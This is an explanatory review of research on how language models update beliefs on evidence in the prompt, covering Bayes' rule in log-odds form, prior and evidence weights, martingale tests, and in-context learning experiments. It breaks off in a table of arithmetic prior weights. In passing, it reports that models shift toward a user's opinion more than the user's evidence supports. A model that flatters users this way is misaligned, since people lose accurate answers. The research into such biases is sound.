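# Systematic biases in how language models update on evidence given in context

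## What ideal updating on evidence in a prompt requires

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use it by writing a prompt, which often contains evidence, such as worked examples, retrieved documents, a colleague's advice, or an objection to the model's last answer. The context is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions and earlier turns. An in-context update is a change in the model's answer, or in its probability for a claim, caused by something in the context.

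Researchers have found many systematic biases in how language models update on evidence, meaning errors that go in a predictable direction. A model may favour whatever it read last, shift its estimate towards an uninformative number, stick to an answer because it has already given it, or move closer to a user's opinion than the user's evidence supports. These biases matter because people now ask models to forecast events, grade other models' work and help oversee systems more capable than the overseer. Identifying a bias requires a standard for unbiased updating, which probability theory supplies.

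### How a fixed model changes its answer

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, and ordinary use doesn't change them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a model processes a prompt. The program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of processing blocks revises each list based on the surrounding tokens, and a last step assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it may draw "David" and then, with "David" now in the context, "Fincher".

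The model's output probabilities are therefore a function of its context. Adding a document changes them, and removing it restores the earlier values. The context also includes text the model has already written, so its reasoning can affect every later token.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that the usual measurements might not track them. A weaker notion of belief is enough for studying bias. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring deference to users, defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities it gives when asked, without assuming a matching inner state.

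That notion would be of little use if the probabilities were unrelated to the model's other behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this relationship in nine models, using up to 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. The study collected sixteen outputs per case, some of them probabilities and some decisions, then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that even where the notion works, a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's do, partly because models readily take a description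 of a situation as a cue to play a role.

### Three readouts, and why they disagree

A readout is a way of measuring a model's belief. Experimenters can read token probabilities, such as the probability of "True" after a statement followed by "True or False?". They can ask for a stated probability, which the model writes as a number. They can also look at the model's choices, such as which answer it gives, which bet it takes, or which test it orders.

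An ideal observer's token probabilities, stated probabilities and choices would all follow from one belief. In a language model, each of these also reflects something besides belief. Token probabilities describe which text is likely to follow, so they depend partly on phrasing. Stated probabilities are generated text, so they can reflect habits learned in training about how people write numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises research finding that stated probabilities are less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Choices also depend on preferences about outcomes and risk.

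A model's token probabilities and the estimates it gives when asked can lead to opposite conclusions about how it uses evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told models about a coin, either by listing 64 tosses or by stating a rate of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token probabilities for the next toss followed the list with a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect tracking, but followed the stated rate with a slope of only 0.01. When the same model and two others, of 8 and 12 billion parameters, were asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, their estimates followed the stated information well but the list only weakly, with slopes of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32. A researcher using only one of these measures would have concluded that the model ignored one of the two forms of evidence. The gap is smaller in some larger models, and the estimates of Qwen3.8-27B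 followed the list with a slope of 0.97.

A model's choices can also be inconsistent with its statements. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, moving through a small text maze, correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general check for medical diagnosis. It collects a model's stated probability and its decision in separate contexts, then tests whether the decision improves predictions of the patient's true condition beyond those based on the stated probability alone. The decisions did improve them, so they drew on information that the stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that in the best models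 a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the outputs together. I would therefore read a stated probability from a strong recent model as a fair measure of belief, but I would be suspicious of one from a small or old model.

The probability a model assigns to an answer does not show how much new evidence would change it. An observer who starts with no view about a coin and has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should give the next head a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first probability to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. To measure the strength of a belief, an experimenter therefore has to supply new evidence and see how much the probability changes.

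### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should the belief move? Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.2. The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. It then reads a report that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false; this factor is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, so the claim is still more likely false than true, even though the evidence favours it.

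Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and on this scale the example becomes −1.39 + 1.10 = −0.29. Each independent piece of evidence adds its log likelihood ratio to the total.

Real updaters may count either term for too much or too little, and a formula with two weights captures this:

posterior log-odds = prior weight × prior log-odds + evidence weight × log likelihood ratio

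An ideal updater gives both the prior and the evidence a weight of 1. A prior weight below 1 is called base-rate neglect. An evidence weight below 1 is under-reaction, and one above 1 is over-reaction. Economists estimate these weights in people with a regression named after David Grether. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports a prior weight of 0.681 and an evidence weight of 2.196 for its human subjects. With those weights, the posterior in the example above would be 0.81 instead of 0.43. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use nearly the same equation for models. They prove that an ideal receiver of outside information has a prior weight of exactly 1, because the sum already includes the prior and any other weight would count it again or discard part of it.

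### What the rule implies for experiments

Addition gives the same total in any order, so the same evidence should lead to the same final belief regardless of its order. This property is called order invariance. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) illustrate it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* with a drug trial of a hundred patients. The order of the patients carries no information by design, so a prediction is incoherent if it depends on whether patient 51 or patient 100 comes first.

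Under the two-weight formula, a final belief that changes when the evidence is reordered indicates a prior weight other than 1. Suppose a model starts at 0.5, applies a prior weight of 0.5 and an evidence weight of 1 at each step, and sees one item with a likelihood ratio of 4 and another with a ratio of 1/4. The two items should cancel, but the belief ends at 0.33 if the favourable item comes first and 0.67 if it comes last, because each step halves the log odds carried over from the previous one. When the prior weight is 1, a wrong evidence weight doesn't create this order effect, since it rescales every item equally, so a model can pass every shuffling test and still under-react badly to evidence.

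The martingale property concerns the average of future beliefs. Take a claim with a prior of 0.3 and a signal that appears with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The signal will appear with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If it appears, the belief should rise to 0.24/0.38 = 0.63; if it does not, the belief should fall to 0.06/0.62 = 0.10. Weighting each result by its probability gives

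0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30

which is the prior again. The belief will certainly move, but nobody can say in advance which way it will move on average. If one could, the updater should have moved already. Now give the updater an evidence weight of 2. The two posteriors become 0.87 and 0.03, and their average is 0.35, a drift that one could have predicted before seeing any evidence.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this property by regressing the update on the prior, which should give a slope of zero for an ideal updater. Falck and colleagues test a version that uses the model's own guesses as data. If a model fills in missing patients with its guesses, its prediction should stay the same on average, because guessing adds no information. They found violations in models up to GPT-4. The property is necessary for good updating but not sufficient, since a model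 that ignored all evidence would also satisfy it.

The size of an update should also depend on the reliability of the source. For a yes-or-no claim, a source that is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is true, has a likelihood ratio of *r*/(1 − *r*). From a prior of 0.3, a report from a source that is right 95% of the time should raise the belief to 0.89, and one from a source that is right 60% of the time should raise it to 0.39. A source that is right half the time should have no effect. Kawada and Kellis show that when there are more than two possible answers, the way the source errs matters too. If a source that is right 80% of the time spreads its mistakes evenly over nine wrong answers, its report has a likelihood ratio of 36, compared with 4 for a yes-or-no claim, because it would rarely give any particular wrong answer. If half of its mistakes fall on one popular wrong answer,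 a report of that answer has a ratio of only 8.

### When the requirements lapse

Each requirement rests on an assumption about the evidence, and prompts often break these assumptions.

When the world can change between observations, recent evidence deserves more weight and a prior weight below 1 is correct. For example, if a door was open with probability 0.9 an hour ago, and doors of this kind change state in 20% of hours, the probability that it is open now is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) includes this step in its equations, shrinking the old odds before new evidence arrives. The average belief that the door is open "now" need not stay constant, because the claim is about a different time each hour.

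The order of evidence can be informative. A later message may correct an earlier one, and an advocate may put the best argument first. Shuffling such a text changes its meaning, so a model that then changes its answer has not made a mistake. Instructions are constraints rather than evidence, so the rules for updating on evidence do not apply to them. Li and colleagues therefore give the instruction "Treat the probability as exactly 0.55, whatever you observe" infinite weight against new observations.

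Sources may also copy one another. Two independent reports from sources that are right 80% of the time have a combined likelihood ratio of 16, which raises a prior of 0.3 to 0.87. If the second source only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 4 and the belief should rise only to 0.63. Someone who knows that the reports overlap, but not by how much, should discount them. Some forecasting systems discount evidence deliberately. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) multiplies the summed evidence by a coefficient, set at 0.35 in one experiment, to offset overconfidence. A model that gives evidence a weight below 1 is therefore not necessarily biased, since the discount may correct for overlap or overconfidence.

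The martingale property also requires the average to be taken using the updater's own probabilities for what it will see. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to claims that are true 70% of the time, unbiased evidence will lower that probability on average, even if the model updates correctly on every item. An experiment that averages over real questions therefore tests the starting probabilities and the updating together.

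### Telling a bias from noise

Models' answers also vary at random. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to sample. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids this sampling noise by working directly with token probabilities. Those are not perfectly stable either. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that they differed between runs of the same prompt through OpenAI's interface even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

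A single before-and-after comparison therefore proves little. Averaging over more runs reduces noise but does not remove bias. Experimenters usually repeat each question many times, change one thing that should make no difference, such as the order of two documents, and test whether the average difference across many questions is distinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues also measure how much harmless rewording changes each model's answers, and use that as a baseline for judging whether two conditions match.

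Averaging reports does not remove every source of bias. A report near 0.98 can err further downwards than upwards, so noise alone can pull high averages towards the middle. Noise in the measured prior also biases the regression of update on prior. If the first reading is too high by chance, the second will usually be lower, and the model will seem to have lowered its estimate when nothing has changed. To correct for this, researchers can measure the prior twice, sort the questions by one reading and compute the update from the other.

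### What to compare with when nobody knows the right answer

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio, and nobody has one for a news article or a user's objection. Experimenters work around this in several ways.

Researchers can construct tasks in which they set the probabilities themselves, as Li and colleagues do with coins. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a model watches a user choose among three flights over five rounds and must infer what the user cares about. An exact Bayesian assistant plays alongside, and one set of tests shuffles the early rounds. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses made-up protein classes, so that knowledge from training can't help, and gives the model every relevant distribution. On the simpler version of that task, recent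 models came close to the exact answer when allowed to reason and were far from it otherwise. Such results are precise, but these tasks give the model the likelihoods. Most evidence in real prompts requires the model to judge how strongly a paragraph of prose supports a claim, which is a different skill.

Human crowds can serve as a reference for updates on realistic material. EvolveCast, a 2025 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, compares a model's forecasts before and after a news item with those of the Metaculus forecasting community at the same two times. Jhang (2026) notes in *Hearsay or Fact?* that nobody controls which outcome the news supports, and that one article may mix several events. The crowd may also have read other things in the meantime. Jhang's own data have only human labels for whether a sentence strengthens or weakens a claim, which can show that a model moved the wrong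 way but not that it moved too far. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) instead uses known outcomes. It adds up each model's changes in log-odds towards the true outcome and finds that after sixteen steps of evidence some models had moved about three times as far as others. This comparison alone cannot show which of them moved the right distance.

Coherence tests check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so they need no outside reference. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities from separate runs to measure a model's prior, its posterior and the probability it assigns to the evidence under each hypothesis. They then compare the actual change in log-odds with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. The slope from regressing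 the actual change on the implied change estimates the evidence weight. A model can pass such a test and still be wrong about the world.

Another practical difficulty is choosing whether to ask for the probabilities in one chat or in separate chats. Filbry and colleagues looked for sets of probabilities that would let a bookmaker profit whatever happened. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets certain to return 1. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets failed this test in nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, the failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. But when a model gives its prior and its posterior in the same chat, the posterior may stay near the prior only because the prior is already in the context. Separate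 chats avoid that influence, but the answers being compared may never have belonged to a single consistent set of beliefs.

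## Whether learning from a prompt is Bayesian

Given the text "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", a language model will usually continue with "Polish", although nobody trained it for this task. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many explain it as implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, the model starts with a prior over the kinds of text the prompt might be and updates that prior with each example, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network. If the view is right, errors should come mostly from bad priors or misjudged likelihoods, not from the updating itself.

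People who call in-context learning Bayesian may mean that a model's predictions match those of an exact Bayesian calculation, that the network carries out such a calculation internally, or that training has made the model a rational judge of evidence written in ordinary prose. The first claim does not imply the second, because a program that only counts heads makes nearly the same predictions as Bayes' rule after a few hundred coin tosses. The second does not imply the third either, since a network that computes exact posteriors for coins could still badly misjudge how strongly a news article supports a forecast.

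### Why predicting text could lead to Bayesian predictions

During training, a model pays a penalty for each token equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The lowest average penalty goes to a model that gives every token its true probability in that context. Now suppose that each text has a hidden source, such as a coin of unknown bias or a type of document. The true probability of the next token is then an average over the possible sources:

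P(next token | context) = sum over sources of P(next token | source, context) × P(source | context)

The last factor is the posterior probability of the source, so the best possible predictor behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) makes this argument, assuming unlimited data and a network that can represent the ideal answer. The argument identifies the predictor that training pushes a network toward, but not how close a real network gets to it.

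Prompts also differ from training text. A biography moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt above jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proved that inference can still work despite this mismatch. In the paper's setting, every document has a hidden concept, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. All the examples in a prompt share one concept. Each example raises the odds in favour of that concept, and each awkward join between examples may lower them. The proof requires an example to raise the odds by more than any join can lower them.

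Suppose the right concept starts at odds of 1 to 100 against its nearest rival, each example is five times as probable under the right concept as under the rival, and each join between examples can favour the rival by a factor of at most three. The odds then grow by a factor of at least 5/3 per example and are better than even after ten examples. If a join could favour the rival by a factor of six, the proof would guarantee nothing. Longer examples help because they carry more information per join.

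The proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution. The separators between examples must not strongly favour one concept, the examples must start in roughly the same way as text that follows a separator in training, and the right concept must not rule out anything in the prompt. The proof shows that the model's most probable answer becomes the best one as the number of examples grows without limit. This result concerns accuracy and does not establish what probability the model should attach to its answer after five examples.

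Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents built from five concepts. The networks learned from prompts, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training documents had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%. This does not by itself contradict the theory. Token order matters in the training documents, so an exact posterior over them need not treat examples as interchangeable.

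Other researchers have since proposed variants, which the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reviews. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the idea of inference over hidden concepts to large models.

### The martingale test

Falck and colleagues tested a stricter hypothesis, which applies to data whose order carries no information. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of it has the same probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden parameter from a prior and then drawn each observation independently given that parameter. For such data, a model is Bayesian in this sense if and only if it treats the sequence as exchangeable.

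The martingale property follows from exchangeability. Suppose a model has read fifty coin tosses. Swapping tosses 51 and 60 changes no probabilities, so both must have the same chance of heads given the first fifty. The model has to generate tosses 51 to 59 itself before it can predict toss 60. Its average prediction for toss 60 over many such continuations must equal its prediction for toss 51. Falck and colleagues call a drift in that average an introspective hallucination.

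*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a model can ignore the order of the context and still lack this property. For example, a model might base its prediction only on the share of heads and always exaggerate that share, predicting 0.7 after 60% heads. Shuffling the tosses doesn't change its predictions, but its own continuations contain too many heads, which pushes its predictions up.

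Falck and colleagues had each model generate many continuations and computed two statistics from them. The first compares the average generated value early and late in a continuation. The second tests whether a value generated at one step predicts how later values will change, which it should not if the model is Bayesian. They ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian program to measure how much variation chance alone would produce. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4, all from 2020 to 2023.

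The coin experiment showed the models fifty tosses of a coin whose probability of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When the models continued the sequence for 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected by chance, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 tosses. Another experiment used 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. The last experiment described eighty patients in words, stating whether each had a symptom and whether each had a disease. The probability of disease was 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from the Bayesian reference.

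Another check measured a model's uncertainty about the coin's bias by the spread of its continuations. This uncertainty should shrink at a known rate as the prompt gets longer. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results do show that these models are not exactly Bayesian on these tasks, but the long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into some other kind of text, it will have done so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues limit the length of their continuations for this reason. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse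 on coins than the largest GPT-3. The findings describe models of that period, and better models may behave differently.

### Near matches on simple data

A model can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as Bayes' rule. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured the loss from these violations in bits, where predicting a fair coin toss incurs a loss of one bit. After 256 binary observations, the losses of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than those of exact Bayesian predictions. These figures include a 1% mixture of a uniform guess, which the researchers added to prevent extreme losses. They also prove that the average excess loss of a single ordering is the sum of the excess loss of the prediction averaged over orderings and an additional loss from relying on one ordering.

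These losses are small for a predictor, but a biased predictor can have losses this small. Predicting 0.58 for a fair coin, for example, also adds a loss of only about 0.02 bits. And after 256 observations the raw frequency of each symbol is almost identical to the Bayesian prediction, so a close fit doesn't show which one a model resembles. The comparison is more informative with little data. After four observations, the order-averaged predictions of both models were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency, by 0.13 and 0.15 bits.

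Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested favoured heads when predicting a coin toss with no earlier tosses in the prompt. Telling a base model (one without instruction tuning) that the coin was biased made little difference, and it still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Listing tosses in the prompt worked much better. Three tosses brought Llama-3.1-8B noticeably closer to the correct probability, though it still had not reached it after a hundred.

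To examine the updating itself, they showed models fifty tosses of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, followed by fifty with a 25% chance. An exact updater for a fixed coin keeps a running count of heads and tails. Gupta and colleagues fitted a version that multiplies both counts by a factor γ before adding each new toss, so that old tosses fade. With γ = 1 nothing fades. With a lower value the total count can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which limits the model's effective memory:

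| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory, in tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors and think the updates are broadly sound. The fitted values suggest the updates are worse than that. Some discounting of older tosses is correct, because the coin changes halfway through, but a memory of one or two tosses is far too short for a coin that changes once in a hundred. Even Llama-3.1-8B would give a thousand tosses of a stable coin the weight of about eight. The models' predictions move towards the evidence, but this is a much weaker property than matching a posterior.

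### What a network can compute

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a network can carry out Bayesian inference by training small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on tasks with known exact answers. In one of these "Bayesian wind tunnels", a hidden rule pairs each of twenty symbols with a different partner. After the model has seen some pairs, the right prediction for a new symbol gives each unused partner equal probability. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, so the network cannot memorise them. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the uncertainty of the exact prediction to within 0.003 bits on average.

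In another task, the transformer had to track a hidden state that changed at random. Its average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. A simpler network of the same size, without attention, had an error of about 0.4 bits at both lengths. The modest increase in the transformer's error on longer sequences suggests that it had learned a general procedure for updating. In the pairing task, removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, which suggests that the calculation uses every layer.

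Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to problems in which a network eliminates hypotheses or tracks a state step by step. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested a harder problem, in which the network must also work out what type of rule it faces. The rule is either a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16, or an arbitrary pairing of inputs with outputs. If both types are equally likely at the start, two input-output pairs consistent with a rotation should raise its probability to 0.94, and three to 0.995.

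When the symbols were ordinary integers, a small transformer learned to do this almost exactly, with an error of 0.12 bits. When the researchers gave the integers new arbitrary names in every sequence, with a key at the start, the error was 1.28 bits. Making the network 112 times larger reduced the error only to 1.17 bits. Arbitrary names that stayed the same across sequences caused no trouble. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the names, so the network's inference depended on how the problem was represented. Large commercial models given the same tasks moved in the right direction, but their errors were roughly 55 times those of the purpose-trained network. Dalal and colleagues treat that figure as rough because they could see only part of those models' output probabilities.

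Wind tunnels show what training on one task can produce, but evidence about ordinary language models has to come from examining their internal activity. Chlon and colleagues found that the running count of symbols could be read from the activity of Qwen2.5-7B. They then copied the relevant part of that activity from one prompt into another with a different count. This moved the prediction 85 to 88% of the way to the first prompt's prediction, while copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the count, which a Bayesian calculation needs but a frequency counter would also use.

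A model can have the right information and still not use it well. Tsvilodub and colleagues test separately whether a model behaves as a Bayesian would, represents the right beliefs, acts on those beliefs, and turns them into choices correctly. In their flight game, a version of Gemma-2 9B fine-tuned on users' true choices agreed with the exact Bayesian recommendation 69% of the time. Its internal activity contained more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected.

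### Evidence in ordinary language

Imran and colleagues use ordinary sentences to compare a model's actual updates with those its own likelihoods imply. In one case, the model compares Shakespeare and Jane Austen as candidates for a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker mentions a preference for "social observers". The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between actual and implied updates over 6,460 such comparisons.

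Imran and colleagues tested base models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. In the Pythia family, it rose from 0.51 at 0.2 billion parameters to 0.68 at 12 billion. Gupta and colleagues saw no such benefit from size when they gave Pythia models coin tosses. Larger models may relate the meanings of sentences better without tracking frequencies better.

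A model can have a high coefficient and still be seriously biased, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would score 1. In the models for which Imran and colleagues report slopes, the actual updates rose by only 0.30 to 0.48 for each unit of expected update. Noise in the measured likelihoods would flatten these slopes, so the under-reaction may be smaller than they suggest. Even the largest Qwen model moved in the direction implied by its own likelihoods only 76% of the time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the coefficient to stated probabilities and to beliefs decoded from a model's internal activity.

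A model can be coherent in this way without understanding the evidence. Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that Bayes' rule redistributes probability over hypotheses that already have a meaning, and cannot explain how a learner came to grasp them or whether it believes them. Correct predictions alone don't show how a model came to grasp a hypothesis or whether it believes it.

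The argument from training only weakly supports the claim that models weigh evidence rationally. An ideal text predictor has an accurate posterior over what comes next in a document, but many documents contain bad reasoning. If a writer ignores a base rate in the first half of an essay, they will probably ignore it in the second half too, so perfect Bayesian inference about the text would reproduce the writer's bias about the world. Instruction tuning makes models less likely to imitate the average writer, but it also replaces the training objective that the Bayesian argument is based on.

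## How much weight models give to prior belief and to new evidence

An update can be the wrong size because the prior weight, the evidence weight or both differ from 1, and one wrong answer rarely shows which. In the cab problem, a standard test of human reasoning, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who names colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The prior log-odds for blue are −1.73 and the testimony adds 1.39, so the probability should be 0.41, but many people answer 0.8. They could reach that answer by ignoring the base rate entirely, or by counting it in full and giving the testimony a weight of 2.25.

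*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, can come from overweighting the prior or from underweighting the evidence. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary the prior while holding the evidence fixed. If the prior log-odds rise from −2 to 0, the final log-odds should also rise by 2. If the final log-odds rise by only 1, the model gives the prior a weight of 0.5, however strong the evidence was.

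A model can give too little weight to both its prior and the evidence. If both weights are 0.5 instead of the correct 1, prior log-odds of −2 and evidence worth +1.5 give final log-odds of −0.25. This is a probability of 0.44, close to the correct 0.38 because the two errors partly cancel. But if the prior log-odds are +2, the same supporting evidence lowers the model's probability from 0.88 to 0.85, when it should raise it to 0.97. A model that neglects its prior is therefore not always easily swayed by evidence. However, *Fooling Yourself* (2026) found in all three versions of its experiment that people who neglect the prior also tend to over-react to evidence.

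### Estimating the weights in language models

Early tests gave models textbook problems such as the cab problem. *CogBias* (2026) reports that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that stating the problem in counts ("15 of 100 cabs") instead of percentages reduces the error in both people and models. Such problems are weak evidence about current models because the training data contains many copies of their solutions.

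Other studies focus on how models respond to evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* measures how far each model's log-odds move from their starting point. This removes the prior's influence completely only if the prior weight is 1. A model with a prior weight of 0.5 and starting log-odds of −2 would move to −1 after reading something uninformative, and the measure would count that move as a response to evidence.

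Imran and colleagues found that their models updated less than half as much as the models' own likelihoods implied, and that the shortfall was larger when the evidence sentence was less probable as text. A model may also misjudge the strength of the evidence before combining it with its prior belief. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that a model asked directly for a log likelihood ratio gave inflated values, often with the wrong sign. Asking the model to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the observations looked under each outcome worked better.

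Li and colleagues measure the strength of a belief as the number of new observations that would carry the same weight. They led nine open-weight models to a belief in different ways, then showed each the same 16 new observations. A belief based on 48 observations should move a quarter of the way towards the rate in the new ones, since 16/(48 + 16) = 0.25. If it moves halfway, the model is giving it the weight of only 16 observations. In these models, the weight of a belief depended less on how much evidence the model had seen than on the form of that evidence and the question used to measure the belief. A single prior weight for a model is therefore at best an average over situations.

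### The evidence-integration law

Kawada and Kellis directly measured the weight a model gives to its prior belief when it already leans towards some answer and a tool or a person proposes one, a common situation when models use tools. Their "evidence-integration law" describes what happens next in three steps.

The starting point is the model's answer distribution before any evidence. For a question such as "What is 4 × 28 + 15?", they record the probability *q*(*y*) that the model gives to an answer *y* when nobody has suggested one. The model then reweights this distribution by raising each probability to the power *w*, the prior weight. With *w* = 0.5, an answer that was a hundred times as probable as another becomes only ten times as probable. Finally, the evidence multiplies the share of the proposed answer by a factor e^φ, and the model rescales all the shares to sum to 1:

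*p*(*y* | evidence) ∝ *q*(*y*)^*w* × e^φ(*y*), where φ(*y*) = 0 for every answer except the proposed one

For the proposed answer against any rival, this gives

final log-odds = *w* × initial log-odds + φ

Suppose the proposed answer starts with log-odds of −2 (a probability of 0.12) against its only rival, the model's original answer, and the evidence adds 1.5. An ideal updater ends at −0.5, a probability of 0.38, and keeps its original answer. A model with a prior weight of 0.5 ends at −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, a probability of 0.62, and switches to the proposed answer. It switches only because it halved its prior log-odds, since both gave the evidence the same weight. A prior weight below 1 also implies that the later of two messages counts for more.

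The equation resembles the two-weight formula, except that φ is the whole contribution of the evidence rather than an evidence weight times a known likelihood ratio. Kawada and Kellis did not tell the models how reliable the source was, so φ has no single correct value, and the experiment can reveal prior neglect more clearly than over-reaction. As a rough benchmark, a φ of about 14 would be justified for a calculator that gives one wrong answer in a thousand, with its errors spread evenly over 900 wrong numbers. The median φ across models ranged from 7 to 27 for a user's report of a calculator result and from 16 to 36 for a tool's output. The highest of these would fit a source that errs less than once in a trillion answers, so some models also gave the evidence far too much weight.

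### How much of the prior survives

The full study covers twelve instruction-tuned open models with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. It includes more than ten million trials in eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logic puzzles, physics, molecular sequences, quantum mechanics and genetics. A program can check the answer to every task.

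For each arithmetic problem, Kawada and Kellis proposed a range of wrong values. For 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, these included 128, 137, 138 and 217. They measured each value's log-odds against the true answer before and after proposing it. The slope of the later log-odds on the earlier ones estimates the prior weight. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot produce this slope, because it compares values for the same problem.

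All nine models that they tested in arithmetic had prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65:

| Model | Prior weight, overall | After a tool's output | After a user's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
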